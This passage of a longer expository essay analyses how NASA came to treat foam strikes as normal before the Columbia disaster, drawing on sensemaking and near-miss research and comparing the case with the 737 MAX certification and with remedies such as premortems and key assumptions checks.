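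In 1990 engineers guessed that gas trapped under the foam was pushing it off, and they poked small vent holes in the foam to let the gas out. The idea was reasonable, but foam kept coming off. Tests after the accident suggested that the mechanisms NASA had mainly blamed for the foam loss could not occur under launch conditions.

NASA did react strongly to some damage. In November 1997 Columbia came back from STS-87 with 308 dents, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers thinned and vented the foam over the next nine missions, and the anomaly stayed open until managers decided that the shedding was down to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level before STS-87. The engineers had reversed the increase, but the earlier shedding also broke the rule.

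The clearest warning came from STS-27R in December 1988, when material from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later said the orbiter looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". One tile was missing, and Gibson thought hot gas might have burned through the skin there if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. NASA changed the nose-cap material and closed the anomaly, a sensible response to that source of debris that did not address foam.

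### What the labels meant

By the 1990s, people at NASA were describing foam loss with a small set of labels, three of which had official definitions. The table compares those definitions with what NASA knew about foam.

| Label | Official meaning | What NASA knew about foam |
|---|---|---|
| In-family | A reportable problem "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" | It had plenty of experience but did not understand the cause |
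| Accepted risk | A threat that NASA understands but cannot fully eliminate, in circumstances unlikely to recur | Foam came off on most flights |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A threat that NASA understands and that poses no danger to crew or vehicle | Nobody had tested the effect of large pieces |
| Turnaround issue | No official definition in the Board's list | Crews could repair the tile damage seen so far |

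Foam didn't properly fit any of the three official definitions. The definition of "in-family" also let the programme approve out-of-limits performance as in-family if it had seen it before, so a label that sounded like an engineering finding could be a management decision. "Turnaround issue" sounded the most harmless, but the original rule had also banned debris that affected turnaround.

In 1992, after STS-50 came back with the largest area of tile damage in Shuttle history, two offices closed the same problem with contradictory conclusions. The Integration Office, which studied how the Shuttle's parts affected one another, called it an "accepted flight risk", which meant it was still a danger. The tank project wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Either conclusion was enough to let the next Shuttle fly, which may be why nobody had to settle the disagreement.

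### An "action" instead of an anomaly

On October 7, 2002, foam from the left ramp hit one of STS-112's boosters and tore a gouge 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Managers at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, by then the Shuttle programme manager, declined and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. This was the first known foam loss from the ramp that NASA had noticed but not classified as an anomaly.

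The action was due on December 5, although STS-113 was scheduled to launch on November 10. NASA later moved the deadline until after Columbia's planned return, so it had decided to fly twice before learning why the foam had come off. Before Columbia's last flight, the left ramp had lost foam on six of the 71 flights with usable pictures. At that rate, the chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights was about 16%.

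The schedule probably influenced the decision. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew before it passed its 180-day limit in orbit. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but many in the workforce said there was, and the Board believed them.

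On October 31 Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, told the readiness review that STS-113 was safe to fly because the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had made it, and the chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The design had changed. Because the chance of losing foam on previous flights was already a problem, his other reasons did not show that STS-113 was safe.

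Smelser's slides also cited 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam, including three with known foam losses from the ramp. Only those three provided much evidence about what happens when a large piece comes off. If one such loss in ten would destroy an orbiter, there would still be a 73% chance of three harmless losses in a row. By the odds rule, those three losses should therefore raise an undecided person's confidence that such losses are harmless only from 50% to 58%. Counting all 112 flights as tests of large foam strikes would make that person almost certain.

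NASA's safety office gave another reassuring estimate, a 99% chance that the ramps would not lose foam on the next flight. It had counted the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail. One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights gives a success rate of about 99%. But the right ramp had never lost foam, and the count left out the earlier losses from the left ramp.

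At the readiness review for STS-113, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, objected to the claim that foam had never been a safety issue. The participants agreed to call it an "accepted risk" instead. The new label was more accurate, but STS-113 flew with no change to the foam. Nobody discussed foam at the readiness review for Columbia's flight, because the rules required discussion of open anomalies and NASA had assigned only an action for the foam loss on STS-112, without classifying it as an anomaly.

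### The strike and the first explanation of it

The foam hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Photo analysts saw the strike the next morning, January 17. Three cameras were positioned to show it, but one had lost track of the Shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb. The foam carried nearly 13,000 foot-pounds of energy by the Board's estimates of its size, density and speed, about two million times the limit in the design rule. A glancing strike delivers only part of that energy, and the heat shield had already survived far more than its specification required, but this strike was well outside NASA's experience.

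United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, classified the strike as "out-of-family". Under NASA's procedures, that classification should have led to a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a clear reporting line to the mission's managers. Instead, the engineers became a Debris Assessment Team, which no manager directed and which had little guidance beyond a deadline of January 24.

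Managers had an explanation before the team had done any analysis. That Friday afternoon, Michael Stoner of United Space Alliance wrote in an e-mail that RCC (reinforced carbon-carbon) was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that the piece of foam didn't look big enough to be a serious threat. Managers then decided that nobody needed to work on the problem over the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway.

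The evidence for Stoner's confidence in RCC was weak. In 1992 Atlantis came back from STS-45 with two gouges in an RCC panel, the larger almost two inches long. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Whatever caused the gouges, they showed that debris could damage a panel.

### Crater

To estimate the damage to the tiles, a Boeing engineer used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will go:

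depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. If the debris keeps the same shape and nothing else changes, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The validated range for the diameter ended at 2 inches, and the foam in the engineers' analysis was 6 inches across, so they were relying on the formula to hold at three times its limit.

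The difference in volume was much larger. Engineers had calibrated Crater with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches and had not tested larger ones because they did not believe any could hit the orbiter. The Board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as big as the largest of those pieces, and the team thought it might be 640 times as big. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he didn't consult the more experienced analysts at Boeing's California office.

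Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the thickness of the tile. The team discounted this partly because Crater did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which was a reasonable but limited objection. Crater had also overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, and the team assumed, without any test, that it would do the same for a piece hundreds of times larger.

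For the wing panels, the analysts used a similar formula that engineers had checked in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would get through the RCC if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did another analysis of the panels.

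The team had explained away the warnings from both formulas, and a prediction of light damage would have reassured everyone. The analysis could therefore hardly have persuaded NASA that the wing was in danger, whatever its result.

In July 2003, engineers working for the investigation fired a block of foam at a real RCC panel at more than 500 miles an hour at Southwest Research Institute in Texas. NASA had never done this test. The foam knocked a hole about 16 inches across in the panel, which refuted the belief that foam could not break one, though it did not prove that Columbia's hole was that size.

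### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew that their estimates depended on where the foam had hit, which military telescopes or satellites might have shown. On January 17 the head of the photo group, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a senior Shuttle manager, for pictures of the wing in orbit. On January 21 a United Space Alliance manager asked Lambert Austin, the head of Shuttle integration, how to get such pictures. The same day Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, wrote to his own department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

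Hale and Austin contacted the military to request pictures, and it began to prepare. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and all of them said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that it wanted pictures. NASA cancelled the request on January 22, within 90 minutes of making it.

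The engineers took the cancellation as an answer to their own request. They heard that they would need to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which they could not do without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find out. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the people with doubts had to prove that the vehicle was unsafe. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but showed it only to a colleague. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

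On January 24 the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, and so many people came that they lined the hallway. The engineers said they had found no safety-of-flight issue, but stressed how uncertain their assumptions were. An hour later McCormack summarized the results for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said there could be serious tile damage. Ham asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" McCormack said, "Right." The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

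By then a flight director had already told Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike, in case a reporter asked. He wrote that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

Over the next few days, Rocha became more comfortable with the analysis. On January 27 a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, and all of them did. Most structural engineers at Johnson Space Center in Houston had accepted the conclusion for the purposes of the mission, but they still wanted pictures because they weren't sure enough of it.

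### "Nothing could be done"

Several people also assumed that a picture of the damage would be useless. On January 21 Ham told her team that the foam hardly mattered while Columbia was in orbit, since "there is not much we can do about it". Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert whom managers trusted most, told Rocha that not much could be done about severe tile damage.

They had some grounds for this, since Columbia had no robot arm on that flight and no repair kit. But nobody at NASA checked the assumption until the Board asked for a study after the accident. The study found that a spacewalk could have inspected the wing. By cutting back their activity, the crew could have made their carbon dioxide filters last until February 15. Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for a March 1 launch, could have been ready on February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew would then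 have crossed to Atlantis in spacesuits.

Rescuing Columbia's crew with Atlantis would have been difficult. NASA would have had to learn of the damage within about a week of Columbia's launch and prepare Atlantis without any setbacks, and the Atlantis crew would have faced the same risk from foam. The study called a rescue "challenging but feasible" and rated a makeshift repair in orbit as high risk.

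Managers thought they couldn't act on a picture, so they saw little reason to get one. Without evidence of serious damage, they also had no reason to find out what they could do. A few engineers did plan for trouble. Robert Daugherty at NASA's Langley centre arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres and found that the crew could survive it. But he sent his favourable results to a wider group than his worst ones, and none of this reached Ham's team.

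### What changed after Challenger, and what came back

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the booster joint, moved control of the Shuttle programme to headquarters, and set up a central safety office. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the same report, notes that the office never got the direct authority over safety that the Challenger commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

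The Shuttle's budget also fell by 40% in purchasing power over the decade before Columbia was lost. NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. It no longer described the Shuttle as "operational" in the way an airliner is, but it still planned flights as if each would leave on or near its scheduled date.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that three old problems had returned by 2003: NASA paid too little attention to results that broke its design rules, its safety staff were mostly silent, and everyone was under schedule pressure. O'Connor is a good example of the safety staff's silence. He had challenged the label for foam in October, but when a colleague called him about pictures in January, he left the decision to the Shuttle's managers.

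Challenger's investigators had found the same habits, and the Board called the parallels "striking". It used Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, for the way foam loss became acceptable. Vaughan adds that design changes and unpredictable flight conditions caused anomalies in many parts on every mission, so one more did not stand out.

Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger in 1986, but managers overruled them. In 2003, the engineers working on Columbia never recommended anything stronger than taking a picture, and they signed off on the official conclusion. The joint redesigned after the first accident removed the danger that had destroyed Challenger, but the redesign did not change what NASA did when another part broke a design rule and the Shuttle came home anyway.

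### Sensemaking

Vaughan's theory explains how foam strikes came to seem normal over twenty years, but it explains less about why people who saw an unusually large strike on film settled on a harmless explanation within a day. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick had been studying such moments since the 1960s as "sensemaking", the process by which people settle on a plausible account of what is happening and act on it.

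*Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. Decision theory usually starts with a known problem and a list of options, but Weick was interested in how people come to think they have one problem and not another. NASA's managers had little left to decide once they saw the foam strike on Columbia as a repair job.

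Four of Weick's ideas help with Columbia.

**Plausibility matters more than accuracy.** People with little time need a story that is good enough to act on, and they tend to keep one that works. VS3 Consultants' *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013) quotes Weick's 1995 book on sensemaking, "Even if accuracy were important, executives seldom produce it." Stoner's e-mail is an example: foam is light, RCC is tough, and every earlier orbiter had survived foam strikes. The story was coherent, matched what people remembered, and let the mission continue.

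The worried engineers' account was also plausible but wrong in an important detail, since much of their concern was about the tiles and the landing gear door, not the wing panels. It still gave them a reason to ask for a picture of the wing. A plausible account is most useful when it leads people to look for evidence that could correct it, and the managers' account gave them no reason to look.

**People act first, and then work out what they were doing and why it made sense.** Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, makes this point with Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forwards but understand it backwards. On January 21 Ham asked what reasons NASA had given for flying after earlier foam losses, and said, "I hope that we had good flight rationale then." The next day she asked two colleagues whether foam's low density meant it could never cause dangerous damage.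 She asked this nearly three months after NASA had cleared STS-113 to fly and six days after it launched Columbia.

Austin began his reply with "NO" and explained that foam could do fatal damage, naming the RCC panels among the critical areas. Schomburg also wrote to another manager that a large enough piece could burn a hole in the orbiter, though he did not expect it this time. So the managers had been clearly told of the general danger, but they kept their view of this strike.

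Weick wrote in 1969 that people make their past actions appear sensible to themselves and to the people they feel accountable to. He later argued that they do this most when they acted by choice, in public, and in a way they can't easily undo. Many of Columbia's managers had attended the review that declared STS-113 safe to fly with foam loss. The Board noted that calling foam a danger in January would have contradicted a consensus that many of them had helped to reach.

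This idea only partly fits Ham. After rereading the charts from that review, she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Someone bound by a public commitment would be expected to overrate the argument. Yet she drew no conclusion about Columbia and instead wanted Smelser to start on a better argument before the next flight, STS-114. She could reject the reasons for the belief and still rely on it, perhaps because nobody had asked her to defend the belief itself.

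**People lose detail when they put impressions into words.** Weick describes how people move from confusing experience to hunches, then to words, and then to action. In *Making Sense of Blurred Images*, his chapter on Columbia in *Organization at the limit* (2005), he argues that to coordinate, people have to replace their first impressions with categories that others can use. Those categories leave out much of what was odd about the original event.

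The best example is how the account of the strike changed between the film and the minutes. The analysts saw a large object burst into fragments against a wing, but they had no clear view of the damage. The engineers developed several scenarios with uncertain sizes, angles and locations. McCormack summarized the scenarios in a few sentences, Ham reduced those to "turnaround issue", and the minutes didn't mention the strike. March and Simon's idea of uncertainty absorption covers the later steps, in which people passed on conclusions without the doubts. Weick's theory of sensemaking also covers the first step, because an analyst who writes "debris hit" has already put the strike in the same category as thousands of small dents.

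Weick also thinks that people tend to treat a new event like an old one because doing so disturbs them less. The engineering log for January 20 includes a comparison of the foam's size with that of the piece from STS-112. The pieces were comparable, but the earlier one had hit a booster, which did not have to survive re-entry.

He recommends acting on both knowledge and doubt, as wildland firefighters do, rather than doubting everything. Firefighters act on what they know about a fire by posting lookouts and keeping in contact, and on their doubts by keeping two escape routes and a safe area. NASA's managers could have believed that Columbia was safe and still asked for pictures, just as a firefighter who expects to put out a fire still marks a way out. Preparing the shuttle Atlantis would have been the equivalent of keeping an escape route.

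### Safety and schedule as rival questions

Dunbar and Garud (2009), in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, argue that people at NASA were trying to answer two competing questions about the foam strike, a difference that Weick's account can obscure. NASA judged itself both on keeping crews safe and on meeting its schedule, and each standard drew together different people, records and routines. The photo analysts and the Debris Assessment Team asked whether the wing could survive re-entry. The Mission Management Team looked at past classifications and asked how the strike would affect upcoming flights.

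Dunbar and Garud reconstructed the flight day by day from the released records, then discussed their account with twelve NASA middle managers. They suggest that neither view could fully replace the other, so the meaning of the strike stayed unsettled and NASA took no action. They also warn that investigators already know from the disaster what the problem was, whereas the people involved had to work out whether there was one.

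They argue that "ask the expert" is poor advice until people agree on what kind of problem they have. Managers relied on Schomburg because he knew tiles and had long experience repairing them. He was not an expert on the RCC panels, but only someone who thought the panels might be in danger would have seen that as a problem.

As a remedy, Dunbar and Garud point to NUMMI, a car plant that had to be both efficient and flexible. Before the plant changed over to a new model, managers appointed a team with members from every department, and they kept it in place until the changeover was finished. NASA's Tiger Team depended on managers first agreeing that an event was unusual, whereas a standing team would not have needed their agreement.

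The argument is useful, but it makes the contest sound more even than it was. The managers who asked about the schedule also had the power to cancel the pictures. They also thought from the first afternoon that the strike was harmless, and they said so repeatedly.

Schedule pressure alone also cannot explain the decision. Losing an orbiter would wreck the launch schedule, so even a manager who cared only about the schedule had a strong reason to find out whether Columbia was damaged. Ignoring the strike would help the schedule only if the foam had done no serious damage. Schedule pressure had helped the belief that foam was harmless survive the October reviews, and by January the managers were relying on that belief.

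### How to test the theory

Sensemaking theory is good at explaining how a label can end an inquiry even when no one hides information or stops caring about the crew. Someone had to produce an answer about an "anomaly" before the next launch, but the deadline for an "action" could slip. Calling the foam strike a "turnaround issue" left the question to the repair crews, who would not see the wing until Columbia had landed.

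But the theory can also explain almost anything after the event. If Ham had ordered the pictures, Weick could have said that the photo analysts noticed an unusual cue, told a plausible story about danger and acted on it. He could say the same of STS-27R, when Mission Control had the crew inspect Atlantis immediately. The theory fits both the inspection in 1988 and the refusal in 2003, so it cannot explain why they differed unless it predicts which conditions should lead to which result.

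Some claims of sensemaking theory can be tested. If labeling a problem leads people to stop investigating it, similar damage should be investigated less when managers call it an "action" than when they call it an "anomaly." Researchers could check this in the records of hundreds of Shuttle problems. If they found no difference after accounting for how serious the damage looked, the labels would be a by-product of what managers already believed.

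If public commitment matters, managers who had approved the STS-113 flight rationale should have been less easily alarmed by the foam strike on Columbia than equally senior managers who had not. If the two groups reacted alike, a belief shared throughout NASA would be enough to explain their behaviour.

The claim about lost detail is the easiest to test. Researchers could give one group of experienced managers the Debris Assessment Team's full briefing, including the team's doubts about size, location and Crater, and give another group McCormack's short summary. Each manager would then decide whether to ask for pictures. If both groups asked equally often, the lost detail would not explain why NASA didn't look.

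## Experiments, later cases and remedies, 1989–2026

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University used experiments to study near misses, events that ended well but could easily have ended badly. In an experiment, researchers decide what each person knows, so they can compare how people judge the same danger given different histories. They can't make that comparison with a real disaster because they can't rerun it with the same managers and a different history.

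### Near misses that feel like successes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate an imaginary project manager. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft kept working because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Although the manager made the same decisions in all three versions, people rated him about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure.

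In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect people's own choices. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same odds of failure, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt the danger was lower and chose to drive more often.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. They also considered whether people had lowered that estimate because they doubted the stated odds, which could make feeling somewhat safer reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks the chance of failure in a storm is either 20% or 40%, with each equally likely. Three storms without a failure should lower their average estimate from 30% to about 26%.

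If engineers behave the same way, an assumption could harden without any change in the files. The failure rate would stay in the specification, and anyone asked for it would give the right number, but people would act as if it were lower. Checking documents for lost hedges would not detect this.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The first interpretation seems to be more common. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, describes the research as "unequivocal" in showing that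 near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them.

Participants in the experiments chose options on a screen and risked nothing, so evidence from real organizations matters. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. This is consistent with the experiments and with the Shuttle program, where NASA changed the booster's nose cap after Atlantis returned badly scarred in 1988 but accepted ordinary foam loss.

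### A hypothesis that became a fact by citation

Scientists cite one another in public, so a researcher can trace how a belief hardened through their papers, which is seldom possible inside a company. The neurologist Steven Greenberg did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles.

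In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers joined by 675 citations, and more than 220,000 chains of citation supporting the claim. If each paper cites three others, a reader tracing the references has nine routes after two steps and 243 after five, and all of them may end at the same few experiments.

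Greenberg then found that, of 214 citations to the early papers with data, 94% went to the four that supported the claim and 6% to the six whose data weakened or contradicted it. Other scientists mostly didn't mention those six papers, though critics had not refuted them.

He called this pattern citation bias, and he described two other kinds of distortion. Amplification happens when papers with no new data, such as reviews, make a claim look better supported by repeating it. Invention covers several practices. Some authors cited papers that did not address the claim, some cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, and some stated as fact what the cited paper had offered only as a hypothesis. That last practice is the first sign of hardening, in which a claim loses its hedge with no new test to justify the change.

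Greenberg found the same distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Applicants sometimes used them to justify requests for money, so the claim was influencing which research got done. The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, noted in 2009 that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. Counting them as separate confirmations would be the same mistake as counting a single valve test five times.

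This case shows that a research community with no launch schedule or chain of command can come to treat a hypothesis as fact. Production pressure and hierarchy may speed up that process, but they aren't necessary for it. Because the case covers only one claim, chosen by a specialist in the disease, we can't infer from it how often citation misleads a field. It also doesn't show that the claim was false.

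### An assumption written into the rules for aircraft

Between October 2018 and March 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a system called MCAS to push the nose down, because the MAX's larger engines tended to push it up. On both flights a faulty sensor exaggerated the angle at which the wing met the air, and MCAS pushed the nose down in response. Five seconds after the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

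Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the fault, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow memorized procedures. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models.

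The word "immediate" came from a flight-test guide published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The guide said "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce such forces, so it treated them as brief. Boeing's design notes, which a committee of the House of Representatives examined in 2020, gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The notes also recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds had made the fault catastrophic.

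Boeing tested the assumption in a way that made it likely to pass. In a simulator, engineers moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, as MCAS would have moved it, and watched how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the broken sensor. In a real aircraft, the sensor fault also set off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore faced several problems at once, instead of the single problem given to the test pilots. Boeing repeated the evaluation in 2016 after it revised MCAS, and left the rating unchanged.

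The flight recorders showed how far the pilots' responses were from the assumed ones. In Ethiopia, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this about three seconds after MCAS stopped, and only partly corrected it. In Indonesia, MCAS acted more than twenty times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push until the final few but never cut off power to the system.

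A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. They eventually cut the power, restored it, saw the trouble return, and cut it again. They landed safely using manual controls. The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight. The assumption that pilots could cope therefore had some basis, though even the crew that landed safely needed several rounds to see what was happening.

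The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations, all to the FAA, including checking other airliners for similar assumptions and finding better ways to test such assumptions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews faced, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

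The FAA's guide kept the words "It is assumed." But once the sentence was in official guidance, a manufacturer could rely on it without showing that it was true of a new system, and the FAA could approve the result. In 2002 the FAA and industry had warned in a joint study that nobody had a satisfactory method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB was still asking for such methods to become a normal part of certification. In these circumstances, people at Boeing and the FAA could rely on the assumption just by following the guide, without believing anything unreasonable about pilots.

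### What 33 studies leave out

Vaughan's idea has spread well beyond NASA. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 studies of the idea in high-risk industries, found by searching four databases. Fourteen were about healthcare, and the rest covered oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, rail, aviation, firefighting and food processing.

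The cases are similar. Train drivers gradually changed how they read signals to keep to the timetable. Workers at a chemical plant broke procedure to meet rising targets. At one hospital, the incident reporting system was so slow and awkward that staff stopped reporting common problems and came to treat them as part of the job. Some studies suggest that a new safety device can make people less careful, because they treat it as a solution when it was meant only as a backstop.

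Sedlar and colleagues grouped the causes under seven headings, including production pressure, culture, leadership and a lack of bad consequences. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare studies. Growing tolerance of risk came up in only three of them, compared with eight of the nine studies of energy and process industries. This could be a real difference between hospitals and refineries, or researchers in the two fields may look for different things.

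Of the 33 studies that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 21 relied on secondary sources and presented no new data, and many of the others were case studies. One person coded all the texts. Sedlar and colleagues rightly call their framework preliminary and untested. The agreement across industries is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the researchers started from Vaughan's theory and described an accident in its terms.

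A deeper problem, which Aldag and Fuller also found in work on groupthink, is that studies of accidents alone cannot show how common the same conditions are where no accident happened. Suppose investigators find production pressure at nine out of ten plants that had accidents. If nine out of ten plants without accidents were also under pressure, the ratio in the odds rule is 1, and the finding is no evidence about causes. If only three in ten were, the finding is 3 to 1 evidence that pressure matters. A follow-up at the University of Aberdeen, where the review began as a doctoral project, tests the framework on reports of real incidents. It will probably have the same gap unless it also includes uneventful operations.

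One study in the review's background comes closer to what is needed, because it covers successful flights as well as lost ones. Dillon and colleagues (2013) counted the anomalies reported on each Shuttle mission and found that the number fell in the years before Challenger and again in the years before Columbia. They thought that people had stopped reporting familiar problems. But reports should also fall as a vehicle matures and engineers fix its problems. Comparing the reports with the physical damage would separate the two explanations. For the seals and the foam, that comparison supports Dillon and colleagues, because both kinds of damage continued after managers stopped calling them anomalies.

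### Appointing someone to disagree

Janis recommended that groups give one member the job of arguing against the favoured plan. This devil's advocate should raise objections that others are too polite or too junior to make, and because the role is assigned, nobody has to take the criticism personally.

Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on devil's advocacy. Typically, some participants read an expert's recommendation before making a business decision, while others also read a critique of it. Those who read the critique did better on average, so using a devil's advocate is probably better than hearing one expert and no criticism. But these were mostly short exercises with written arguments, and none of the participants had spent years defending the plan.

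Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters prompted others to come up with more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did, including one known to hold the view he was told to argue. In a related experiment, role-played dissent seemed to make people think of more support for what they already believed. One likely reason is that people see little point in engaging seriously with an advocate who they know can't be persuaded and won't be upset to lose.

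Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members started out with different preferences were less inclined to look only for supporting information than groups that started out in agreement. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less than a real difference of opinion.

These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while the other two teams compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. The practical lesson is to find the people who already disagree before appointing a critic. NASA's shuttle program had such people in Ray in 1977, Boisjoly in 1985 and Rocha in 2003. They needed someone with the power to order a test, not another critic, and neither kind of experiment measured whether dissent leads anyone to order one.

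### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. An engineer who would hesitate to say "I think this will fail" can say "the seals were too cold" without sounding disloyal, because everyone has been asked to explain the failure.

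In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), participants explained events that were described as either certain or merely possible, and set in either the past or the future. They gave longer explanations with more concrete detail when the event was certain. Klein cited the experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because placing the event in the past made little difference by itself and the researchers had no way of checking whether the explanations were correct.

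More reasons may still be useful, since a team can't investigate a danger nobody has mentioned. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by having 178 people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A fairer test would be to run premortems on many real projects and check whether the listed reasons were the ones that caused trouble.

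The premortem also normally happens at the start of a project, when people still remember what they are assuming. A premortem in 1973 might well have listed "both seals leak" as a cause of failure. By 1985 the team had an analysis they could use to answer that objection. For a premortem to help then, they would have needed to hold another one and take the objection as seriously as if they were hearing it for the first time.

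### Writing the assumptions down

American intelligence agencies teach a method aimed more directly at the hardening of assumptions. The CIA's 2009 handbook on analytic techniques calls it the key assumptions check. Analysts write down their current conclusion, then list every premise it requires, stated or unstated. They ask why each premise must be true, how confident they are in it, where that confidence comes from, and what new information would make them give it up. They then make a final list of the premises the conclusion can't do without.

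The handbook's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington-area sniper. Police and commentators assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The attackers were two black men in a blue car. Listing the assumptions might have reminded police how little they had to go on and kept them from passing over cars that didn't match, though it would not have given them the right description.

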